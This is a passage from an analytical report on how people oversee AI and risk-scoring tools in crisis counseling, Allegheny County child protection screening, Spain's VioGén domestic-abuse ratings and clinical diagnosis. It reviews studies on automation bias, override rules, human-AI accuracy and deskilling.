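The study did not involve AI drafting, but it suggests that drafting could hinder counselors' learning. If counselors improve by learning to handle the moments they find difficult, and they ask the copilot for a draft when they are stuck, they may miss the practice they need.

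AI can also provide that practice before anyone is at risk. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested a training system called CARE with 94 novices in the United States and Britain. Each novice chatted with a simulated patient for 10 minutes, practiced with another for 20 minutes and then took a 10-minute test with a third. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could also read AI feedback on each message, but only after sending it. The feedback explained what to improve and suggested an alternative reply.

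Those who got feedback improved at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain. Those who only practiced did not improve at either, and their empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations. The feedback group finished 0.72 standard deviations ahead on empathy, mainly because the practice-only group had got worse. The feedback group's own gain of 0.23 was not statistically significant.

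Louie and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the decline. Their simulated patients resisted advice, and novices in both groups learned to give less unsuitable advice. But the patients reacted similarly to empathic and unempathic messages, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathic. Practice with a simulated patient can therefore reinforce good or bad habits, depending on which behavior gets a response.

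The study had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether CARE is better than role-play with a colleague. Software scored the novices' skills, with some errors, and they were tested only minutes after practicing. The scenarios also left out suicidal thoughts, the topic a crisis counselor most needs to practice discussing. Wellcome is funding a project to develop CARE into a feedback tool for non-specialist counselors in India, using more than 4,000 therapy sessions in Hindi.

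### Which design keeps the counselor engaged

A tool that waits for the counselor to write something first seems most likely to keep the counselor engaged. HAILEY mostly works that way, and CARE always does. The 113 tool also leaves the writing to the counselor, but reading five examples during a crisis takes attention away from the client, and few counselors found the right moment to do it. Tools that write complete drafts require the least engagement. Pham and colleagues themselves conclude that having counselors approve or edit whole messages may favor efficiency over engagement.

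This ranking is based on how the tools work, because none of the studies measured engagement directly. Clicking to insert a sentence can also become a habit. Nearly two-thirds of the HAILEY users in the main analysis typically used its suggestions directly instead of putting the ideas into their own words.

If drafts let a counselor answer more clients, a line with a long queue could reasonably accept some loss of engagement, though the Indian study relied on counselors' own views of efficiency and did not time them. Pham and colleagues suggest compromises, such as limiting how many drafts a counselor can request in one conversation, or offering only a single component, like an expression of empathy or a safety alert. They also propose sending clients who are happy to talk to an AI to an automated service. This would give counselors more time for everyone else, but it depends on the automated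 service being safe.

A proper comparison would randomly assign shifts to have AI write complete drafts, suggest small edits or not be used at all. It would record whether clients stayed to the end of the conversation, whether counselors asked the necessary safety questions and how clients felt some days later. It would also test the counselors regularly without the tool. The Indian helpline could use its existing records to check how many drafts its counselors reject and whether clients have suspected that an AI was involved more often since March 2025.

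## Risk scores in child protection and domestic abuse

Child protection screeners and police officers often get a risk score with no reasons attached and have to decide whether to believe it, whereas a counselor who dislikes a copilot's draft can see what is wrong with it and rewrite it. Two such scores have been in use long enough for researchers to study how staff treat them. One helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. The other, VioGén, rates the danger to women in Spain who report violence by a current or former partner.

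### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how a report moves through the system:

1. A teacher, doctor, relative or neighbor reports a concern about a child. The county must investigate anything that meets the state's legal definition of abuse. For the remaining reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener decides whether to investigate.
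2. The screener reads the allegation and looks up the family in a database that links records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services.
3. The screener runs the tool. For each child in the home, a statistical model uses the linked records to estimate the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. The tool turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest.
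4. If that score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. Families with low scores and no young children get the opposite notice, but the screener can investigate them without special approval.
5. An investigator from another office visits the home, without seeing the score.

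The intake office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024). The department's director, Erin Dalton, argues in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make around 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The database holds hundreds of items on a family, far more than a screener can weigh during a shift. But the model uses only records and doesn't take into account what the caller told the screener.

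### When the scores were wrong

Early on, faulty database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool displayed some scores that were too low or too high. The county disclosed the fault, which let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, test whether screeners had followed the incorrect scores. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

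Screeners sent about 45 percent of reports for investigation both before and after the launch, but the tool changed which ones they chose. The share they investigated among reports that deserved the high-risk label rose from 58 to 71 percent. They still used their own judgment, investigating 66 percent of all the reports that carried the label but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake.

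Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, since the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families investigated.

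This evidence is encouraging, but the errors were fairly easy to catch because screeners could still check the score against the correct history in the county's database. Checking the database would not help them notice when a model gives too much weight to an accurate record. These screeners had also learned their job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start with it would do as well. Screeners still investigated most of the families mistakenly labelled high-risk. Many of those families had scores close to the level for that label, so it is unclear how many the screeners would have investigated without it.

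### Race and the screener's discretion

About half of the reports to the county involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. After the county sent them corrected data in April 2022, they repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these results:

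| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Part of the tool's larger gap comes from the cutoff in the hypothetical policy, which would have investigated every child with a high score, or 58 percent of children. A stricter policy, limited to children whose scores triggered the supervisor rule, would have investigated 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. That gap is smaller in percentage points, but Black children would still have been 56 percent more likely than white children to be investigated. When screeners decided, Black children were 16 percent more likely to be investigated. The screeners' discretion therefore reduced the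 disparity at either cutoff.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared screeners' decisions on 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and by 6 points among families with the highest scores.

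A score with a large racial gap could still make screeners' decisions more equal. Before the tool, screeners investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score. Making investigation the default for every high score would have its largest effect on white families whom screeners had not been investigating.

How much the gap narrowed is uncertain. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a fall of only 0.7 points, but they cover a shorter period and are not adjusted for other changes. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the overall gap widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. Two of that paper's three authors helped build the tool.

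The corrected data also changed whether the tool or the screeners appeared more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than screeners who used it. In the corrected analysis, it would have been 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They add that the screeners' idea of a correct decision differed from the tool's measure, so scoring both by that measure was unfair to the screeners.

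### Predicting removal

Allegheny County DHS's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts a court's decision to remove the child. A child can suffer harm that nobody reports, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. If officials have been too quick to remove children from a certain kind of family, the model will rate similar families as high-risk, and the county will investigate more of them.

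Disability is the main example in this dispute. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the tool marked parents with disabilities as risky. Its data include behavioral health records, which often reveal a disability. The two groups also criticized the tool for rating people by association and for giving no way to amend old data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both.

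The county cites an ethics review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Greater accuracy is a good reason to use a tool if it predicts the right outcome. But accuracy in predicting removals would not address the objection of parents who say the removals themselves were unjust.

NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary child removals, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR expects the tool to come under scrutiny as well. The ruling does not decide whether the tool discriminates.

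The county still says it uses the tool, and Rittenhouse and colleagues treat the version it adopted in 2019 as the latest. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were using similar tools.

### How VioGén sets the level of protection

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, they had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules.

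A police officer interviews the woman and fills in a questionnaire, which for most of the system's recent history had 35 questions. One asks whether the man's aggression or threats have escalated in the past six months. The software adds up the answers, weighting some more heavily than others, and rates the risk that the same man will attack her again. The levels are now low, medium, high and extreme.

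Only a police officer may fill in the form. The officer should check the woman's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and what police saw at the scene. An officer must complete an assessment before the woman leaves the station. Officers can then repeat it for up to 72 hours as they learn more, so they should answer "don't know" to fewer questions. A report with every answer goes to the judge and the prosecutor.

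Each level requires certain protection. A woman at low risk mostly gets follow-up calls, one at high risk may get patrols near her home, and one at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock. The level also determines how soon police must reassess her:

| Level | Longest time between later assessments |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
| Low | 60 days with a court order in force, otherwise 90 |

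A wrong rating can therefore delay a woman's follow-up as well as leave her with less protection. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman in Benalmádena who went to the police in January 2025. VioGén rated her at medium risk, so police had 30 days to follow up. She died three weeks later in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. Police would have followed up within a week if she had been rated at high risk, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

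### When officers leave the level alone

Officers can raise the risk level if they have evidence that the questionnaire did not cover, but they cannot lower it. In practice, they rarely change it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result 95 percent of the time. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for an investigation that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

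The software may often make the decision, but the 95 percent figure alone can't prove that it does, although critics treat it as proof. The figure includes cases in which the officer thought the level was right and cases in which the officer thought it was too high but could not lower it. It also doesn't show how many levels officers should have raised. To detect automation bias, a researcher would need to find cases with clear warning signs that the questionnaire doesn't cover, then count how often officers acted on those signs.

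Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggested to the newspaper that officers record their own judgment before they see the software's. That would give the ministry the measurement it lacks, a record of every disagreement, including those that officers now keep to themselves.

To override a score, an officer also needs information that the software lacks, and in Spain both depend on much the same interview. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. Police noted in a report that she was tired and wanted to go home. Her neighbors told the newspaper that nobody had interviewed them. VioGén rated her at low risk, the officers accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Allegheny's screeners could catch a bad score because they had a second source of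 information. If an interview is rushed, the questionnaire and the officer's impression may be wrong in the same direction.

Some women withhold information because they are afraid or ashamed. One, whom the newspaper calls Luz, repeatedly got a low risk rating in a village where she knew some of the officers. After she found a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received protection day and night.

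Judges also see the score, so they may not provide the independent second check they are supposed to. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman asked for a restraining order after her husband had punched and choked her. The judge refused, citing VioGén's "negligible" rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Another judge, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who hears gender violence cases in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with low ratings. The criminologist Juan José Medina said that no systematic study had measured VioGén's influence on courts or police.

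### Women killed after low ratings

According to the Interior Ministry, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024, and VioGén had assessed 247 of them. The other women had never come to the attention of the police. The ministry would not release the 247 ratings, so the New York Times used reports from a judicial agency that covered 98 of the killings. In 55 of those killings (56 percent), VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

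The ratings may still have been useful. In 2024, about 83 percent of women with active cases had a rating in the lower range. If the same was true in the years of the killings, women with higher ratings were killed at nearly four times the rate of women with lower ratings. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different periods and some killings happened long after the first assessment. Police protection would also have reduced deaths among women with higher ratings, so their risk without it was probably higher still.

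Most of the deaths were in the lower categories because those categories contain so many women. The ministry says that about 0.03 percent of the women VioGén has assessed were later killed, or roughly one in 3,300. As with suicide, an event this rare is very hard to predict for one person. Repeat attacks are much more common. The ministry says that 14 percent of women rated low risk and 8 percent of those rated negligible risk reported further harm. These reports are a better reason than the deaths to question the support that women with low ratings receive, because many of these women might have benefited from more than a phone call.

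### An audit from outside, and a redesign

In 2018, Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén confidentially and for free. The ministry did not take up the offer. Eticas then audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a group for survivors of domestic violence, and published the results as *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The auditors had no access to the code or data, so they interviewed women, lawyers and support organizations and used public records.

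*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary by Eticas, says that 80 percent of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén and 35 percent knew their own risk score. Such interviews can reveal what goes wrong in a police station, but they can't measure how accurate the risk scores are. Eticas also pointed out that most published studies of VioGén came from people who had helped develop it or had ties to the ministry or the police.

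Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit when the BBC asked about it. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he said. This is a fair criticism of any accuracy estimate, but Eticas had no data because of the ministry. He worries that an external audit could compromise the women's security. He also says the chance of further violence falls substantially once a woman is under police protection.

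The ministry has since rebuilt the system as VioGén-2, which began running in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). New police rules took effect in mid-2025. They abolish the "negligible" risk level, which, according to Eticas, had applied to 45 percent of cases. They also address one of the auditors' findings by requiring police, at the first reassessment, to tell the woman her risk level, the main indicators behind it and the specific dangers she faces, and to agree a personal safety plan with her.

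The software also separates the risk of a killing from the risk of another assault. It can mark a case as potentially lethal even when the risk level is medium, and recommend that the court order a further evaluation. This is sensible because the two risks may have different warning signs, and a single level can't show both.

Abolishing the lowest risk level, "negligible", may help less than it seems to. Police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer had more than 100 women to look after. If the number of officers stays the same, moving women from "negligible" to "low" could leave officers with less time for each woman.

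### A checklist without an automatic level

The New York Times reports that parts of Britain have used predictive algorithms for domestic violence. Some British police forces use a checklist called DARA, and police or social workers may use DASH, the Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-based Violence Assessment. AlgorithmWatch calls DASH the British equivalent of VioGén, but describes it as a paper checklist that helps an officer get an idea of the situation.

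Eticas distinguishes actuarial assessment, in which a formula turns answers into a rating, from structured professional judgment, in which professionals ask standard questions but draw their own conclusions. VioGén is actuarial, while DASH is closer to structured professional judgment. An officer with a checklist has no computed level to accept or override and must form a view, so nobody can blame software for it. But two officers may reach different conclusions from the same answers, and a tired or inexperienced officer gets no warning when the answers indicate serious danger.

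### Who can override, and in which direction

The Allegheny tool and VioGén both leave a person in charge, but they give that person different powers.

| | Allegheny | VioGén |
|---|---|---|
| Who can override | The screener, with a supervisor's approval for some decisions | The officer |
| In which direction | Both, but dropping a high-risk report needs approval | Upward only |
| Other information | The caller's account and the county's records | The interview, witnesses, documents and the scene |
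| Time | More than 80 decisions a day across the office | Before the woman leaves the station, with revisions for 72 hours |
| What a high score leads to | An investigation by someone who has not seen the score | Compulsory protection |

Both sets of rules make it easier to increase intervention than to reduce it. Under the cost rule, this is justified if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. The argument is stronger in Spain, where the woman has usually asked for help and setting the risk level too high mainly wastes police time. In Allegheny, the burden of a false alarm falls on the family. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on another child protection score, notes that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic. Requiring a supervisor to approve every decision not to investigate a high-scoring family may protect some children, but it also makes screeners less likely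 to spare a family that an investigation would harm.

A one-way override has drawbacks in Spain too. An officer who can see that a high level is a mistake must still provide the protection that goes with it, and may have less time for a woman whose low level is also a mistake. The override may also conflict with the EU AI Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) considers VioGén likely to count as high-risk under the Act. If so, a power only to raise the level may not satisfy the Act's rule on overriding or reversing an output.

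A better rule for Spain would still let officers raise a risk level immediately, but would also let a specialist lower it after a second assessment, with written reasons. Allegheny could ask for written reasons in both directions, so that needless investigations get as much attention as missed ones.

### When protection changes the outcome

A risk score that leads to protection is harder to judge than a weather forecast, because the protection may prevent the event the score predicted.

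Suppose 100 women are rated at extreme risk and another 100 at low risk, and that without help, 40 women in the first group and 14 in the second would be attacked again. If police protection prevents 35 of the 40 attacks in the first group, the records will include five attacks on women rated at extreme risk and 14 on women rated at low risk. Anyone who looked only at the records would conclude that the women with low ratings were in more danger. A model trained on those records might then give low ratings to the women in the greatest danger, and they would lose the protection that had prevented most of the attacks.

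The Spanish government says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 percent of cases since 2007, and credits VioGén. The fall may be due to VioGén's risk ratings, the protection women receive, or other changes in the law and the police over those 17 years. Part of it may also come from a change in who reports attacks. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues examined whether women born abroad suffer fewer repeat attacks or just go back to the police less often. They found that these women were heavily overrepresented among those killed after an earlier report. A model that counts only reported attacks will wrongly count women as safe when they are attacked again but do not report it.

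In Allegheny, the screener's decision also affects the measurement. A court is much more likely to remove a child after an investigation, so the decision to investigate helps produce the outcome the tool predicts. If the screener drops the report and the child suffers harm that nobody reports, the decision counts as correct. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a miss when a screener dropped a report and a child from that family entered foster care within six months. Misses fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of reports about white children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. The drop is welcome, but it covers only children whom someone reported again or whom the county found in some other way.

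Investigations that confirmed none of the allegations fell by 18 percent for both groups of children, but rose among the abuse reports that the county had to investigate regardless of the score. This makes it less likely that a general trend explains the improvement.

*Better Together?* describes an experiment in which chance determined whether screeners could see a risk score. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell when screeners could see the score, perhaps because it freed them to concentrate on other details of the allegation. This is the most convincing evidence because the agency does not control hospital admissions. The racial gap in investigations also narrowed among low-risk children, although few of the children in the experiment were Black.

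Spain could hardly withhold protection from women at random, but researchers could compare women who scored just above the threshold for a higher level with those just below it. The two groups would be in nearly the same danger but get different protection, so a difference in later attacks, hospital visits or deaths would show what the protection achieved. The study would need the ministry's data, including the score behind each level. López-Ossorio's worry about security does not rule that out, since Stapleton and colleagues analyzed Allegheny's child protection records, with the names removed, inside a secure facility at Carnegie Mellon University.

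## How reliably people correct the machine

Police in Spain rarely change VioGén's risk level, while screeners in Allegheny County often overrode scores they doubted. An override can remove an error or add one, so how often people override the AI doesn't show whether they improve the decisions. To test that, researchers have to compare the decisions a person and the AI make together against those each makes alone.

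### A test for the pair

A service that presents human review as a safeguard is claiming that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Comparing the pair with the person alone only tests whether the AI helps the person. The service should show that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 messages into urgent and not urgent and gets 900 right. A reviewer then checks every message. She corrects 40 of the 100 errors but overturns 54 of the 900 right answers, leaving 886 right. If she would have got 800 right by herself, the AI has helped her get 86 more right, but the AI alone would have made 14 fewer mistakes than the two together.

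Write e for the AI's error rate, c for the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o for the share of its right answers that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > o × (1 − e)

When the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, a reviewer improves the results only if she is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The reviewer in the example was less than seven times as likely. If the AI's error rate fell to 2 percent, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore start to make the results worse as the AI improves.

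This count gives all errors equal weight, which a crisis service should not do. If the 40 errors she corrected were urgent messages the AI had missed, and the 54 she added only sent safe people to a counselor, her review was worthwhile. A fair test would count misses and false alarms separately and weight them by the harm each causes.

### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, converting each result into standard deviations so that different kinds of test can be compared. On average, humans working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than humans alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score 6.4 points higher than humans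 alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

The loss against the better partner depended on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing text, images or other open content) | +0.19, not statistically significant |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 |
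| AI better than the human | −0.54 |

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to distrust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

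Risk scores support decision tasks and copilots' drafts belong to creation tasks, so these averages give some reason to expect more from copilots than from risk scores. But only 34 results came from creation tasks, and better text doesn't necessarily make a client safer. The standard is also slightly harsher than the choice a manager faces, because managers often don't know in advance whether the person or the AI is better.

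Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

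AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual results are probably wrong. The overall pattern is more believable because it matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

### Clinicians working with language models

Recent medical studies show the same pattern in more detail. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered, saw the answer from an AI called CORA and the passages it cited, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

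The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of the same 736 decisions. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions CORA got wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 it got right. The physicians were about three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one, but to match CORA's accuracy, given its error rate, they needed to be seven times as likely.

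Citations made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right. When a physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, the physician deferred to CORA in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support its answer, and in 2 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing citations. The result still matters for crisis handoffs, because a note that quotes the person's own words could make a wrong inference look well supported.

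Earlier trials reached similar conclusions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians given GPT-4 for a set of written cases scored 76 percent, physicians without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. Sánchez (2026) reports these scores in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. A later trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, compared physicians who consulted an AI first with physicians who used it for a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

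These trials used written cases with known answers, which suit a language model. A real patient can leave out the important symptom, and then the clinician's questions matter more than the diagnosis drawn from the patient's replies.

The evidence is thinner in psychiatry. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated psychiatric interviews. The best models matched an expert panel on 72 percent of items and did better than about 64 percent of the clinicians. Clinicians tended to see symptoms the experts did not, while the models more often marked items as impossible to assess.

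People and models gain the most from working together when they make different mistakes. In one study, when two clinicians disagreed, using a model to break the tie gave more accurate results than picking one of the clinicians at random. But the researchers simulated the tie-breaking afterward, so no clinician had to decide whether to believe the model.

Some errors in psychiatry should be easy for a clinician to catch. In *PsychBench* (2025), a test of models now several generations old, a third of the medication errors involved treatment that conflicted with the patient's current condition, such as an antidepressant for someone with pronounced manic symptoms. A psychiatrist with time to read the recommendation properly would probably notice that.

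### Automation bias and its opposite

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84.0 percent of breast imaging cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct, and in 67.3 percent when it was wrong. The drop was concentrated among trainees early in their residency.

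People trained in how AI fails can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none, even though consulting it was optional.

Incorrect advice can also lower accuracy more than correct advice raises it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percent after correct advice and fell by 7 percent after incorrect advice. At those rates, the AI would have to be right more than 70 percent of the time to improve their accuracy overall.

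People can also rely on the machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one measure, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its advice too little weight.

Some studies find little harm. In a randomized trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6 percent of 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in 2.3 percent of the observations, so pathologists had few chances to be misled. Using a strict definition, the researchers counted 12 cases in which adopting a wrong prediction did harm, or about one for every ten wrong predictions.

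*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's report on the patient and those of physicians who had not. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the reports wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

### Alerts at Vanderbilt

People must notice an AI's output before they can correct it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of alerting clinicians in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. These clinics did not routinely ask patients about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used their medical records to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2 percent or higher, the system randomly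 showed the clinician either a pop-up that interrupted their work or only a notice in the patient's on-screen summary.

The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits in six months. The results were:

| | Pop-up | Notice only | Similar patients a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% | – |
| Clinician's notes recorded an assessment | 22% | 4% | 8% |

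The pop-up clearly worked better than the notice, but the size of the difference is less certain. The 42 percent figure is based on what clinicians selected on the screen, and only about half of those visits had an assessment in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have selected the option and then not asked.

The trial did not test whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts or deaths. It was too small for that, and the records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts in the 30 days after any of the visits. It also had no concurrent group without alerts, so the comparison with the year before is weaker than the comparison between the two designs.

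The 561 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of about 3.4 percent, which would mean around 19 suicide attempts, but none were recorded. Some attempts may never have reached Vanderbilt's records, and the assessments may have helped a few patients. Even so, the model probably overstated the risk in these clinics, so the trial can't show that clinicians were wrong to ignore a pop-up.

Clinicians who see many needless alerts may stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. Walsh and colleagues name it as the main drawback of interrupting people, but they did not measure it. Their 71 clinicians each got about four pop-ups in six months, too few to cause fatigue. Clinicians acted on only 4 percent of the notices, which are a better example of ignored alerts. A clinic could measure fatigue directly by comparing each clinician's responses to the first ten alerts with their response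 to the fiftieth.

Fewer alerts would help. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* finds that the extra work depends on the alert threshold, how a clinic handles repeated alerts about one patient, and how many alerts concern people whose clinicians already know about the risk. A clinic could suppress those last alerts without losing any information.

### Time pressure

Managers often introduce AI to save time, but checking its output takes time. In a trial that *AI Consilium* summarizes, physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than physicians without it, but took longer. Some of that improvement might have disappeared if a manager had shortened appointments because the physicians had AI. The trial compared physicians with and without GPT-4, so it can't show how much a tighter schedule would reduce accuracy.

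A crisis counselor has less time than these physicians and can't set a case aside. The client waits for an answer while the counselor checks a copilot's draft against the last 20 messages.

### Losing the skill to notice

Reviewers need to be good at the task themselves, and routine use of AI may make them worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. Sánchez reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the clinics could explain some of the drop.

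A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI:

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
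| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as Budzyń and colleagues found. However, Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of at least 5 millimeters, so they would have missed any loss of skill at spotting smaller ones, which AI often helps doctors find.

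Neither study provides much evidence about crisis work. Finding a polyp is a visual task, and the doctor still performs the whole examination while the AI marks suspicious spots. A counselor who sends complete drafts written by a copilot hands over more of the task, so the loss of skill could be larger, but talking to a client also involves skills that the copilot doesn't take over. The Indian counselors' worry about losing skill therefore remains untested.

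### Green, Elish and Article 14

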